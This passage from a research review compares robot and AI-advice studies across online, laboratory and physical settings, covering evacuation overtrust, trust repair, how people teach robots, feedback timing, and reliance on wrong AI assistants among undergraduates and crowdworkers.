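Holbrook and colleagues report that people took the shooting seriously and behaved much as they had in earlier physical studies. However, the robot makes a mistake in every version of the scenario, including the comparison condition, where it announces that it will power down and then does nothing. The design can therefore show how many people follow a robot that has made mistakes, but not how many more would have followed one that had made none.

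Studies of evacuation without robots also tend to find that people choose similar exits in virtual and physical settings. Feng, Duives and Hoogendoorn found this in *Using virtual reality to study pedestrian exit choice behaviour during evacuations*, which compared a field experiment with 360-degree video on a smartphone headset. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* describes earlier work on hotel fires where on-screen choices matched real ones in only some scenarios. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, bystanders influenced people in the same direction in both settings, but people responded less to the alarm in virtual reality.

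These results support using headsets to study where people go, but they provide less evidence about browser studies. Zhang, Paes and colleagues write in *Comparative analysis of fire evacuation decision-making* that systematic comparisons between headsets and ordinary screens are still scarce.

### Whether an apology brings people back

The virtual office experiment also tested whether a robot could regain people's trust after a detour. When some participants reached the meeting room, a speech bubble above the robot showed an apology or a promise to be a better guide. Others saw the apology or promise only after the fire began, when the robot was asking them to follow it again. Another group saw the words "This exit is closer" during the fire.

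After a detour with no message, 24% of people followed the robot. All three late messages raised that share significantly, and the late apology and late promise raised it to about the level of a robot that had never made a detour. Neither early message had a significant effect. Robinette and colleagues therefore advise that robots wait to address a mistake until people next have to decide whether to trust them. They suspect that a promise about "next time" does little to persuade people because there may be no next time.

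The evidence about timing is stronger for promises than for apologies. A late promise worked significantly better than an early one (p = 0.003), but the difference between late and early apologies could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Wagner also concludes in slides that timing matters, after online tests with 844 people and then 800 more.

The analysis may also exaggerate how well the messages worked. Robinette and colleagues excluded 131 of the 450 people with usable answers for failing a question about what the robot had told them, leaving 319. That check presumably removed inattentive people only from the groups that got a message. People who read a robot's messages closely may also be more willing to follow it, so excluding the others would make every message look more effective than it was. The exclusions would not by themselves explain why late messages worked better than early ones.

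The message about the closer exit is worrying because the two exits were about equally far away. Online participants who had just seen the robot get lost still believed this convenient claim without checking it, so overtrust isn't confined to real buildings. In a later simulation, *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations also made people more likely to follow a robot when a crowd was going the other way.

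In 2017, Robinette and colleagues still listed repeating the apology experiment with a real robot as future work. There seems to be no published repeat with a physical evacuation robot. The building experiment could not have tested the effect of an apology, because everyone followed the robot without one. A physical test would first need a mistake bad enough to make people reluctant to follow the robot, such as an obvious error during the emergency.

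Other researchers have tried to repair trust in person, though not in evacuations. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), 24 people on a Danish campus met a humanoid robot about 32 centimetres tall. The researchers excluded ten because of technical problems. Among the remaining 14, trust was higher after the robot tried to repair it than just after the robot violated it (p = 0.01). Everyone seems to have gone through the same stages in the same order, so trust might have recovered without the repair.

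Reviews of the wider research do not settle how well robots can repair trust after a mistake. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) and *When Robots Say No* (2025) both describe the results as mixed. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) is more positive, identifying explanations, apologies and promises as consistently the most effective strategies. However, it says they restore trust only partially and that their success may depend on the type of failure.

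Trust seems to be harder to repair after repeated failures. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no strategy fully restored people's trust in a robot that kept violating it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of people were willing to let the robot try again after one failure, but 63% were after two. The building experiment staged only one detour before the alarm, so its volunteers may have excused a first mistake but might not have excused a second.

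## Do people correct and teach a machine the same way in person?

The people in the smoke-filled building could follow the robot or ignore it, but they couldn't tell it that it had taken a wrong turn. Someone who works beside a robot every day needs to be able to stop it, correct it or show it a better way. Developers want the robot to learn from this feedback.

Researchers have rarely compared how people teach a robot online and in person. Three of the projects below used both a physical robot and a virtual or remote one, but none reported a test of whether people taught it differently. Two other experiments came closer. *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Rogers and Howard found an agent's embodiment affected how much people rewarded or punished it in a financial advice task. Honig and Oron-Gilad compared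 the hand gestures people used to communicate with robots in a laboratory study and in an online survey answered on video. The setting had no effect on seven of the eight gestures, according to Gittens. People may therefore choose the same command in both settings but differ in how much they praise or scold, though two experiments with such different tasks can only suggest this.

### What a robot can learn from a person

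In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2024) imagine someone teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. The person might guide the arm through the whole job, push it when it holds the leg at the wrong angle, and later rank its attempts. Each gives the robot different information.

Evaluative feedback is a judgement of what the robot has just done, such as "good", "bad" or 7 out of 10. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use it. The TAMER method treats the judgement as a reward, and policy shaping treats it as a statement about whether the action was correct. COACH treats it as a measure of how much better the action was than the robot's usual behaviour in that situation, so "good" can mean that a clumsy robot has improved.

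A reward model that learns from preferences commonly gives each attempt a score R and sets the chance that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B at 1/(1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))). If A scores one point more than B, that chance is about 73%, whatever the two scores are.

A demonstration shows the robot what to do, and the robot has to work out what the person was trying to achieve. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, used a method that considers many possible goals, written θ, and assumes that people usually choose good actions but sometimes slip:

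p(action | situation, θ) ∝ e^(βQ)

Q is the total reward expected after that action if θ is the goal, and β sets how reliably people pick the best action. After each demonstration, the robot multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability of the action under that goal, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a robot assigns a 90% probability to the rule that objects belong in the closest of three bins, and 10% to the rule that they belong in the bin of the same shape. A person then puts a square block in a square bin further away. If people follow the true rule 90% of the time and choose each of the other bins 5% of the time, multiplying each rule's starting probability by the chance of this placement gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the same-shape rule and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the closest-bin rule. The probability of the same-shape rule therefore rises from 10% to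 67%. The robot would have learned nothing from a square block whose closest bin was also square, so how much it learns depends on which examples the teacher chooses.

When a person physically corrects a robot, the robot compares its planned path with the path the person pushed it into, and gives more weight to whatever the new path does better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, say such methods assume that people step in only when the robot is going clearly wrong, can tell whether it needs correcting, and balance precision against physical effort.

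| Signal | What people do in person | What a browser can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Speak, press a button or react visibly | The judgement, though its timing depends on the interface |
| Preference | Watch two attempts and choose one | Almost everything, if a video shows the differences that matter |
| Demonstration | Do the task, or guide the arm through it | The person's choices in a simulation, but not the feel of the arm |
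| Physical correction | Push the arm while it moves | A direction or a new end point, but not the force |

Two studies of the Kinova Gen3 robot arm illustrate the last row. Wang and colleagues' participants took hold of the arm in a laboratory and moved it to a different target, while sensors recorded its position and the turning force on its joints ten times a second. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024), online participants watched recordings that lasted about 20 seconds. Some could choose an instruction from a list of seven, such as "move to left" or "open gripper", but they couldn't stop the arm or feel it resist.

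The missing force may be informative, because corrections that took more effort in the laboratory tended to end closer to the right position and angle. A robot could therefore give more weight to a firm push than to a light one. But the relationship was weak in every condition, and it was especially weak when a robot that often failed also exaggerated its movements to make its goal clear.

### Teaching a character on a screen and a robot in the room

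In the online part of the 2019 project, 87 Mechanical Turk workers taught an on-screen character to sort objects into three numbered bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught the task twice. The first time, the character did not respond. The second time, whenever the person picked an object, the character moved towards the bin it predicted, and a message confirmed its prediction.

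Some people taught a character that began with a strong bias towards the closest bin. Seeing its guesses led them to demonstrate more of the outer-ring objects it needed, and it eventually sorted more accurately. Other people taught a character that couldn't take shape into account. They kept giving it more outer-ring examples before they realised it would never learn.

Sandy Huang and colleagues then had 17 students teach a PR2, a large two-armed robot, using the same layout of objects and bins. The robot had the bias towards the closest bin, but it showed its guesses only by turning its head. Nobody told the students what the head movements meant. Nine worked it out. The others thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from.

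Among the nine, the robot's guesses had the same main effects as online. People showed more outer-ring objects, and the robot learned better. The other eight didn't change their teaching, and their robot didn't learn better. Practice probably doesn't explain the improvement, because both groups had taught once without the cue, but the nine may have been better teachers.

This is useful evidence that people can adapt their teaching to a physical robot much as they do to a character on a screen. But the researchers didn't test whether the cue's effect differed between the two settings, although they measured how people taught in both. They also changed the cue, the participants and the learner all at once. Looking separately at the nine students who understood the gaze cue also makes it seem more effective than it would be in practice, because a developer would have to design for everyone.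 With only 17 students, the share who would understand it could be anywhere from about 28% to 77%.

The head movement probably caused more of the trouble than the robot's presence did. A character on a screen that only turned its head might have confused just as many people, and the museum robot's lights also confused people.

*Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) compared a simulated robot with a physical one, but examined only how well the algorithm learned. A 28-year-old man helped control the elbow of a small humanoid robot through an armband that read his muscle signals, while pressing keys to reward or punish the robot's movements. The robot had to copy a repeated movement of its other arm.

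The physical robot learned less well than the simulated one, which Mathewson and Pilarski attributed to causes such as heat, inertia and mechanical jitter. A teacher could therefore get worse results from a real robot without teaching differently. They had only one human subject and didn't compare his feedback to the two robots, so their experiment can't show whether people teach them differently.

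Gittens's pilot had a better design for comparing behaviour, because the same seven men took part in both settings and Gittens varied which came first. Their average scores for effort and frustration were more than twice as high over video as in person. The robot often failed to recognise speech, and people sometimes shouted or changed their pronunciation to make it respond. Over video, shouting could distort the sound so badly that the robot couldn't process the command.

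Repeating a command after the robot ignores it is a simple correction, so counting the repeats would have measured teaching directly. Gittens didn't count them, so nobody knows whether the men corrected the robot more often over video. The connection may also have caused some of the trouble.

### Do people speak differently to a physical robot?

People often adapt their speech to a computer, for example by repeating its words, apparently to make sure it understands. If they did this more with a physical robot, spoken corrections collected online would have the wrong vocabulary.

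The evidence so far suggests that people's wording changes little when a robot is on a screen rather than in the room. Eighty-five people learning German played language games with either a small humanoid robot or an on-screen version of it. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they copied the robot's words or sentence structures. With about 42 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. Everyone came to the researchers for the session, so the study didn't test how people talk to a robot from home.

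Fischer found that people's sentences were about as long and complex with a robot as with a virtual agent, but that people used more conversational features with the robot, such as calling it by name. A speech system trained on online recordings might therefore recognise "the blue one" but be less well trained on the name or chat that comes before it.

The language learners also thought the on-screen version understood speech better than the physical robot did. People who doubt that a robot understands them might repeat or simplify their corrections, but the experiment did not measure corrections.

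### How much feedback, and how soon?

Most research on how people teach robots uses only one setting. *CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recruited 46 people in the atrium of a university building, but they rated a simulated robot on a screen. *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (Christofi and Baraka, 2024) had 58 people teach a simulated arm to reach for targets. *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had 36 people sit with a physical robot and score its moves in a card game.

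| Study | People | What they taught or judged | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | Physical arm placing shapes in holes | Laboratory, with hands on the arm |
| Georgiou and colleagues | 36 | Physical robot choosing cards | In person |
| Candon and colleagues | 71 | Physical robot playing a game on a screen | In person, beside the robot |
| Fang and colleagues | 46 | Simulated robot assembling parts and preparing coffee | Public atrium, on a screen |
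| Christofi and Baraka | 58 | Simulated arm reaching for targets | Simulation |
| Jindan Huang and colleagues | 62 | Videos of a physical arm making a salad | Online, through Prolific |
| Yu and colleagues | 90 | Videos of a physical arm pressing a button | Online, through Mechanical Turk |

How much feedback people give seems to depend heavily on what else they have to do. Candon and colleagues' participants played Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot, each controlling a spaceship, and could press one key for "good job" or another for "bad job". The median was about four presses a minute, and the average was eight. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon says people gave little feedback because they were concentrating on the game.

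By contrast, Jindan Huang and colleagues required at least one piece of feedback on every video, and Fang and colleagues' simulation paused every 30 actions for a rating. Developers who rely on such studies could easily overestimate how much feedback a busy person will volunteer. But the robot's presence isn't necessarily the reason people volunteer little feedback, since someone playing the same game at home might press the keys just as rarely.

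Candon studied people playing Space Invaders both online and in person, but analysed faces in the first study and key presses in the second, so the two can't show whether people react differently when the robot is beside them. In the online study, run during the pandemic, players' facial reactions could predict fairly well which behaviour they preferred, though one woman looked confused and upset only because she had just lost a life. Candon used the game with a physical robot once people could visit the laboratory again.

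Missing feedback also matters, because some algorithms treat it as approval. Wang and colleagues programmed their robot arm to get either 25% or 75% of 64 placements right, and told people that it was learning and that they would earn more if it succeeded. They report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the less competent robot's mistakes and 2.8% of the more competent robot's. People also made more unnecessary corrections to the more competent robot (9.8% compared with 2.0%). Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard.

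These figures don't fit with another result in the same paper. The less competent robot was due to make 48 mistakes and 16 correct placements. If people missed 11.3% of the mistakes, they left about 5 mistakes and 16 correct placements alone, so mistakes would make up about 26% of the placements they didn't correct. Wang and colleagues report 4.1%. For the competent robot, the share should be about 1%, but they report 7.1%.

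If the labels for the two robots were swapped, the expected shares would be about 4% and 9%, which are much closer to the published figures. People may therefore have missed more of the competent robot's mistakes, as Wang and colleagues predicted. That would be more worrying for safety, because people would be paying the least attention to the robots they had most reason to trust. Until someone checks the data, it is unclear which robot's mistakes people missed more often.

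The studies also measured delay from different starting points. In the atrium, the simulated robot waited for people to respond, which they usually did about one second after a prompt appeared. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not represent continuous interaction. During Space Invaders, people next gave feedback an average of 3.2 seconds after a reminder that came before the robot tried a new behaviour, and 6.4 seconds after one that came afterwards. Wang and colleagues' participants typically took hold of the arm 13 to 15 seconds after it began moving.

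The one-second figure is how long people took to answer a question, whereas the 13-second figure includes the time the arm spent carrying a shape before anything looked wrong. The numbers therefore don't show that feedback takes longer in person. A fair comparison would measure the time from the same visible mistake in both settings.

### Praise, blame and detail

In the Space Invaders study, 83.5% of the feedback was positive. People may have been polite to a robot sitting next to them, but the robot also played well. Four participants said they praised it when it did better than they did.

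People can also start rating a robot more generously when it isn't in the room. Yu and colleagues showed online workers 100 short clips, then showed them the same 100 again without telling them. Of the 90 workers, 48 gave noticeably higher ratings the second time and 26 gave noticeably lower ones. A researcher who showed people a robot first on video and then in person might mistake this drift for an effect of the robot's presence.

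Errors seem to make people give more detailed feedback, at least online. When the robot arm in Jindan Huang and colleagues' videos made a mistake, people chose a shorter part of the recording to give feedback on. Those who could choose between judging and instructing were more likely to instruct after an error and to judge after a success. People who wrote comments wrote more after errors but didn't take significantly longer.

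The feedback options also affected how people responded. In one video, the robot poured dishwasher pods into the salad. More people just chose "bad" for this error than for the others, and one explained that the robot didn't understand a concept, so instructions about movement couldn't fix the problem. Someone in the same kitchen could take the pods away, but that wouldn't explain the concept to the robot either.

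Jindan Huang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in person, where teaching can last longer and the robot may change as it learns. In Christofi and Baraka's study, participants could give only a limited amount of feedback and demonstrations, and they tended to use evaluative feedback earlier than demonstrations. A study with a single round of videos could miss this change in strategy.

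In-person tasks can also produce corrections that people don't intend as feedback. Candon now studies people making pizza with a robot. If the robot hands over an ingredient and the person sets it aside, the robot could infer that it chose the wrong ingredient, or at least the wrong moment. People watching a recording can't correct the robot in this way.

People also teach so differently from one another that the effect of changing participants could be mistaken for an effect of changing the setting. In 2011, *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* found considerable variation in style among 44 people teaching a simulated robot. In Georgiou and colleagues' card game, the robot had to find the one correct set of three cards among twelve. Nine people scored its failures mainly by how many of the correct cards it had picked, seven by how close its choice came to obeying the rules, and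 20 by both. Machine learning models trained on some of these scoring strategies learned the game significantly better than models trained on others.

Fang and colleagues looked for traits that might explain such differences. People with more experience of robots gave ratings that agreed more often with a calculated measure of the robot's performance, but the correlation was weak (0.25). With 46 people, the 95% interval is about −0.04 to 0.50, so there may be no relationship.

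Adding raters' personal traits to a model raised its accuracy at predicting ratings on a five-point scale from 33% to 56%. This gain probably exaggerates the traits' importance, because Fang and colleagues divided the ratings at random and the same people appeared in both the training and the test data. The model could have identified people from their questionnaire answers and predicted their usual ratings, so it might do much worse with someone new.

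### What a shift would do to the learner

No study has yet shown that a robot's physical presence makes people give slower, kinder or less frequent feedback. All three effects are plausible, and each would affect the robot's learning differently.

If people scored every attempt two points higher out of 10 in person than online, a robot that treats scores above 5 as praise would accept attempts that online viewers scored 4. A robot that learns from which of two attempts people prefer would be unaffected, because both attempts would gain two points. If people instead gave less feedback in person, a robot that treats silence as approval would repeat more of its mistakes.

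Late feedback can also make a robot apply a correction to the wrong action. The robot has to determine which of its recent actions a person was reacting to, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose the table-clearing robot starts a new action every 0.5 seconds. Online viewers press "bad" 0.8 seconds after a mistake begins, so its developers program it to apply the feedback to whichever action began 0.8 seconds before the press. If people in person press the button 0.5 seconds later than online viewers, perhaps because they are holding a glass, the robot applies the feedback to the action after the mistake.

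| Action | Starts at | Mistake? | Online: press at 1.3 seconds | In person: press at 1.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the plate | 0.0 seconds | No | | |
| Tilts the plate | 0.5 seconds | Yes | Blamed | |
| Levels the plate | 1.0 seconds | No | | Blamed |
| Moves the plate to a tray | 1.5 seconds | No | | |

Suppose each action starts with a score of 0, and each "bad" moves the blamed action's score halfway to −1. After three mistakes online, tilting has a score of −0.875. After three in person, tilting is still at 0 and levelling is at −0.875. The in-person teacher has accidentally taught the robot to avoid levelling, the action that would have saved the food. More feedback makes this worse, because each press lowers levelling's score further.

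The robot could instead divide the blame equally among all actions that began between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds before the press. Tilting would then get half the blame in both settings, and the other half would go to lifting when people teach online and to levelling when they teach in person. If the actions before and after the tilt vary, tilting will eventually get the most blame, but the robot will need more feedback to learn.

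Delays affect faster robots more. Mathewson and Pilarski's robot chose an action about every 30 milliseconds, so a half-second delay spans about 17 actions. The part of their algorithm that chooses actions reduces the credit for an earlier action to 30% of its previous value at every step, which leaves about a billionth after 17 steps. They also let each key press carry over to later steps, but only 1% of it remained after each step.

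This may help explain why their robot learned worst when it relied on human reward alone. They blame noisy feedback and possible errors in how they carried the reward over. But the delay may have mattered less than you would expect from these numbers, because a slow-moving elbow will often be in a similar position half a second later.

Many teaching studies would not reveal this problem. Sandy Huang and colleagues' learners waited for the next example, Fang and colleagues' simulation paused for each rating, and Jindan Huang and colleagues let people mark the part of the video they meant. A robot that keeps moving has none of these safeguards. Its developers could measure the delay by having each new owner press a button when the robot makes an obvious, planned mistake. They could then correct for a constant delay of half a second, but not for one that grows when the owner is busy cooking.

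## Do crowdworkers and laboratory participants respond to AI advice alike?

When an AI system exists only on a screen, researchers can keep the screen the same and change only the participants, who are usually crowdworkers or the student volunteers common in laboratory studies. Many studies compare these two groups on ordinary judgement tasks, but far fewer compare how they respond to AI advice.

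### The same task for different people

In *Comparing the Similarity of Responses Received from Studies in Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, Bartneck, Duenser and colleagues (2015) asked people which of six emotions they saw on the faces of 94 LEGO figures. The researchers gave the same online questionnaire to 29 MTurk workers in the United States, 32 students in a New Zealand university library and 185 members of LEGO fan forums. Another 209 MTurk workers rated the faces as separate small tasks and could stop whenever they liked. Only the MTurk workers earned money.

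The table shows how many faces two groups rated differently. A face counts if a statistical model with separate ratings for each group fitted much better than one with shared ratings.

| Groups compared | Faces with strongly different ratings |
|---|---|
| MTurk questionnaire and students | 33 of 94 (35%) |
| MTurk questionnaire and forum members | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| MTurk separate tasks and students | 14 of 94 (15%) |
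| MTurk separate tasks and forum members | 19 of 94 (20%) |
| Students and forum members | 4 of 94 (4%) |

Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the differences are too small to matter in practice, because every group used the six emotions about equally often overall. In one passage they put the gap for the MTurk questionnaire at 15–20% of faces, but their table gives those percentages for the separate tasks. Their conclusion is fair for estimating how many of the figures look happy. But a developer training a reward model needs to know what people think of each output, and for that purpose strong disagreement on a third of the faces is a lot.

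The cause is unclear. Nationality may play a part, but the forum members, who could have come from anywhere, agreed with the New Zealand students on nearly every face. Neither group was paid. The workers who filled in the questionnaire also agreed with one another more than the students did. On average, 70% of them chose the most popular emotion for a face, compared with 64% of students. These faces have no correct answers, so a developer couldn't check whether the higher agreement meant better data.

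Bartneck and colleagues report that earlier comparisons in interface research had found closer agreement. Heer and Bostock reproduced laboratory results about visual perception on MTurk. Komarov, Reinecke and Gajos found no significant difference between MTurk workers and laboratory participants who tested graphical interfaces. Agreement was weaker when Kittur, Chi and Suh asked MTurk workers to rate the quality of Wikipedia articles. The workers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.50 with those of experienced Wikipedia users (p = 0.07), and many answers looked invalid. When workers had to answer some checkable questions about each article before rating it, the correlation rose and became significant, so part of the gap seems to have come from the task rather than the workers.

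The largest of these comparisons is Many Labs, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014). It included 6,344 people across 27 laboratory samples and 9 online samples. All of them completed short versions of well-known psychology experiments in a web browser. Ten of the 13 effects tested replicated consistently.

For each effect, Klein and colleagues tested whether its size differed between the laboratory and online, and between the United States and other countries. Ten of the 32 tests were significant, but no interaction had a partial η² above 0.022. Differences that produce such small values are not necessarily negligible. In a study with four equal groups, two effects that differ by D standard deviations produce a partial η² of roughly D²/16, so 0.022 corresponds to a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. If the robot's apology in the earlier invented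 example lost half its effect in person, the partial η² would be only about 0.007.

The sample size is a better reason to accept the result. With 6,344 people in four equal groups, the standard error of an interaction would be 4/√6,344, or about 0.05 standard deviations. A nonsignificant test would then rule out differences larger than about 0.2 standard deviations, which is far more precision than any of the robot studies achieved.

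Klein and colleagues chose experiments that were short, simple and suitable for a browser, and none involved an AI system. The closest to AI advice is anchoring, in which a number that is clearly too high or too low pulls people's estimates towards it. Anchoring appeared both online and in the laboratory, but its size varied more between samples than most other effects. Klein and colleagues suggest this may be because the samples differed in what they knew about, for example, the height of Mount Everest. Such knowledge could matter just as much when the number comes from an AI.

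### Good advice taken and bad advice refused

To measure reliance on AI advice, researchers usually ask someone a question, show them the AI's answer and let them answer again. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. Without the person's first answer, researchers can't tell whether the person followed the AI or would have given the same answer anyway.

Two measures use the cases where the person and the AI disagree at first:

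Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ times the person began wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct answer ÷ times the person began right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a group of students and a group of crowdworkers each disagree with an AI 100 times on yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right in half of those cases.

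| | Students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Switched overall | 50% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 50% |
| Correct final answers | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The students could usually tell good AI advice from bad, while the crowdworkers did only about as well as chance. Counting how often people switched would not reveal this difference, because the two groups switched about equally often.

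Even the relative measures can be misleading when groups differ in knowledge, because people's first answers determine which questions count. Someone who knows little physics will mostly get the easy physics questions right, so their relative self-reliance will mostly reflect whether they keep correct answers to easy questions when the AI disagrees. A physicist's score will reflect hard questions too. Comparing the groups question by question would reduce this problem.

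Researchers haven't settled on one measure of reliance either. Ten of the 22 studies checked whether people's final answers followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, ten used the relative measures, and two used a third approach. A study of students and a study of crowdworkers may therefore reach different results only because they measure reliance differently.

### An assistant that is always wrong

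*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, the last of which recruited Prolific users instead of undergraduates. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

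The advisor was usually an AI assistant that argued for the answer the researchers assigned it. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one was right half the time. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

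| Experiment | People analysed | Feedback | Fifth question | Adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 undergraduates | Yes | One they were unsure about | Helpful 95%, mixed 80%, unhelpful 61% |
| 2 | 128 undergraduates | No | One they were unsure about | Helpful 90%, mixed 88%, unhelpful 89% |
| 3 | 420 undergraduates | Yes for about half | One they were sure about and had right | With feedback: helpful 67%, unhelpful 21%. Without: helpful 38%, unhelpful 48% |
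| 4 | 386 Prolific users | Yes | One they were sure about, right or wrong | Helpful 90%, mixed 55% |

The figures for experiment 3 exclude people who saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The figures for experiment 4 cover only the 140 people who consulted an AI, since the others consulted another participant or acted as advisors.

With feedback, undergraduates followed the helpful assistant much more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The samples were large enough to make this second result informative. In experiment 3, the 95% interval for the helpful assistant's advantage without feedback runs from about −30 to 10 percentage points, far below the 46-point advantage with feedback. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people in that experiment to receive feedback or not, so a change in the kind of student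 taking part can't explain the result.

People noticed some of the errors. During the first four conversations in experiment 3, undergraduates who received no feedback and disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But resisting a false claim didn't make them more suspicious of the AI later.

Stated trust was also a poor measure of reliance. After experiment 1, people who had used the unhelpful assistant rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7, although they had adopted its answer in 61% of the final conversations.

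### What happened on Prolific

The undergraduates also took part online, so experiment 4 changed the participant pool but still tested people remotely. Jones and colleagues switched to Prolific so that some participants could advise others, which required several people to be online at once. They also replaced OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, dropped six of the 30 questions, removed the unhelpful assistant and gave everyone feedback.

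The effect of feedback on reliance held up in one respect. Prolific users followed an assistant with a perfect record more often than one with a mixed record (90% against 55%). The gap in experiment 1 was smaller, at 15 points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.086).

The difference between those gaps probably comes from the questions. The undergraduates had been only 21% sure of their answers to the fifth question on average, and almost any assistant could change their minds. Their fourth question is a better comparison, because they had been about as sure of their answers to it as the Prolific users were of theirs to the fifth. The table shows how often people adopted the answer of an assistant that disagreed with them.

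| | Undergraduates, experiment 1 | Prolific users, experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed assistant, first conversation | 77% | 74% |
| Mixed assistant, later conversation | 54% (fourth) | 55% (fifth) |
| Helpful assistant, later conversation | 95% (fourth) | 90% (fifth) |

On this comparison, the undergraduates and Prolific users look much the same. Both groups began by trusting the AI and lost trust at a similar rate as they saw it make mistakes. However, each undergraduate figure comes from only about 20 people, so the true rates could differ by 20 points or more. The comparison is also imperfect because the helpful assistant was always right in the undergraduates' fourth conversation but only half the time in the Prolific users' fifth.

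The more worrying finding, that people keep following a consistently wrong assistant when nobody corrects it, has not been tested on Prolific users, none of whom met the unhelpful assistant or went without feedback. It therefore rests on undergraduates from one American university, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. A repeat would be cheap. The effect of feedback was easy to detect in Experiment 3 with 203 people in conversations, and the same number of Prolific users would cost about $2,200 at the $11 each that Jones and colleagues paid, plus the platform's fees.

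Researchers seem to rarely repeat a reliance finding in a second participant pool. Even this repeat was a by-product of needing participants online at the same time.

### What the pay rewards

Checking an AI's advice takes time that crowdworkers could spend on another paid task. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a worker earns five cents for each correct answer. If 30 seconds of checking raises the worker's chance of being right to 90%, it adds half a cent to their expected pay. In the same 30 seconds, they could earn ten cents on a task that pays $12 an hour. A worker who copies the AI may therefore be using their time sensibly, whatever they think of its advice. A student who has to stay in a laboratory for the full hour gains nothing by hurrying, though course credit gives them no financial reason to check either.

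*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and eight did not mention incentives. Most of the researchers gave no reason for the amounts they paid, and only 12 studies discussed how pay might have affected the results.

Some bonuses could encourage the behaviour that researchers want to measure. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% of the answers right. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, people could expect to earn that bonus by copying every answer, including the wrong ones. Another study paid five cents for a correct prediction and deducted two cents for a wrong one. In the example above, that penalty would raise the value of 30 seconds' checking only from 0.5 to 0.7 cents.

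A prize for the best participant can be worth even less. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), MTurk workers earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes of choosing which ingredient to replace on a plate of food. The best performer in each of three batches got another $3. With 260 workers in total, the prize was worth an average of between three and four cents per worker.

The researchers removed 49 of the 260 workers because these workers had chosen, on more than 55% of the questions, to replace an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. Those 49 got every question wrong, so keeping them would have made people seem more likely to ignore good advice. Careless workers who always click on the AI's suggestion instead make people seem over-reliant, and a check for impossible answers won't catch them if the AI's suggestions are plausible.

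Researchers disagree about how much stakes matter. Kaur and colleagues describe one study in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake did not affect lay people's trust in a model. These results are compatible, since people's reliance on a model can change without their trust in it changing, and the second study tested only a small range of stakes. Jones and colleagues paid nobody for accuracy, so their experiments can't show whether either pool would have been more careful with money at risk.

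### What people know and what they are used to

How sure people are of their own answers seems to have a large effect on whether they accept bad AI advice. Using data from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI would talk someone out of a correct answer 82% of the time if they were 50% sure of it, and 60% of the time if they were 90% sure. Two participant pools could therefore differ by 20 points in how often they reject bad advice because one knows more about the subject.

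Personality had a much smaller effect. Among the undergraduates, people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but a one-standard-deviation difference in this trait changed the AI's success rate by only about four points. People who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade, but only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so real expertise might still make a difference.

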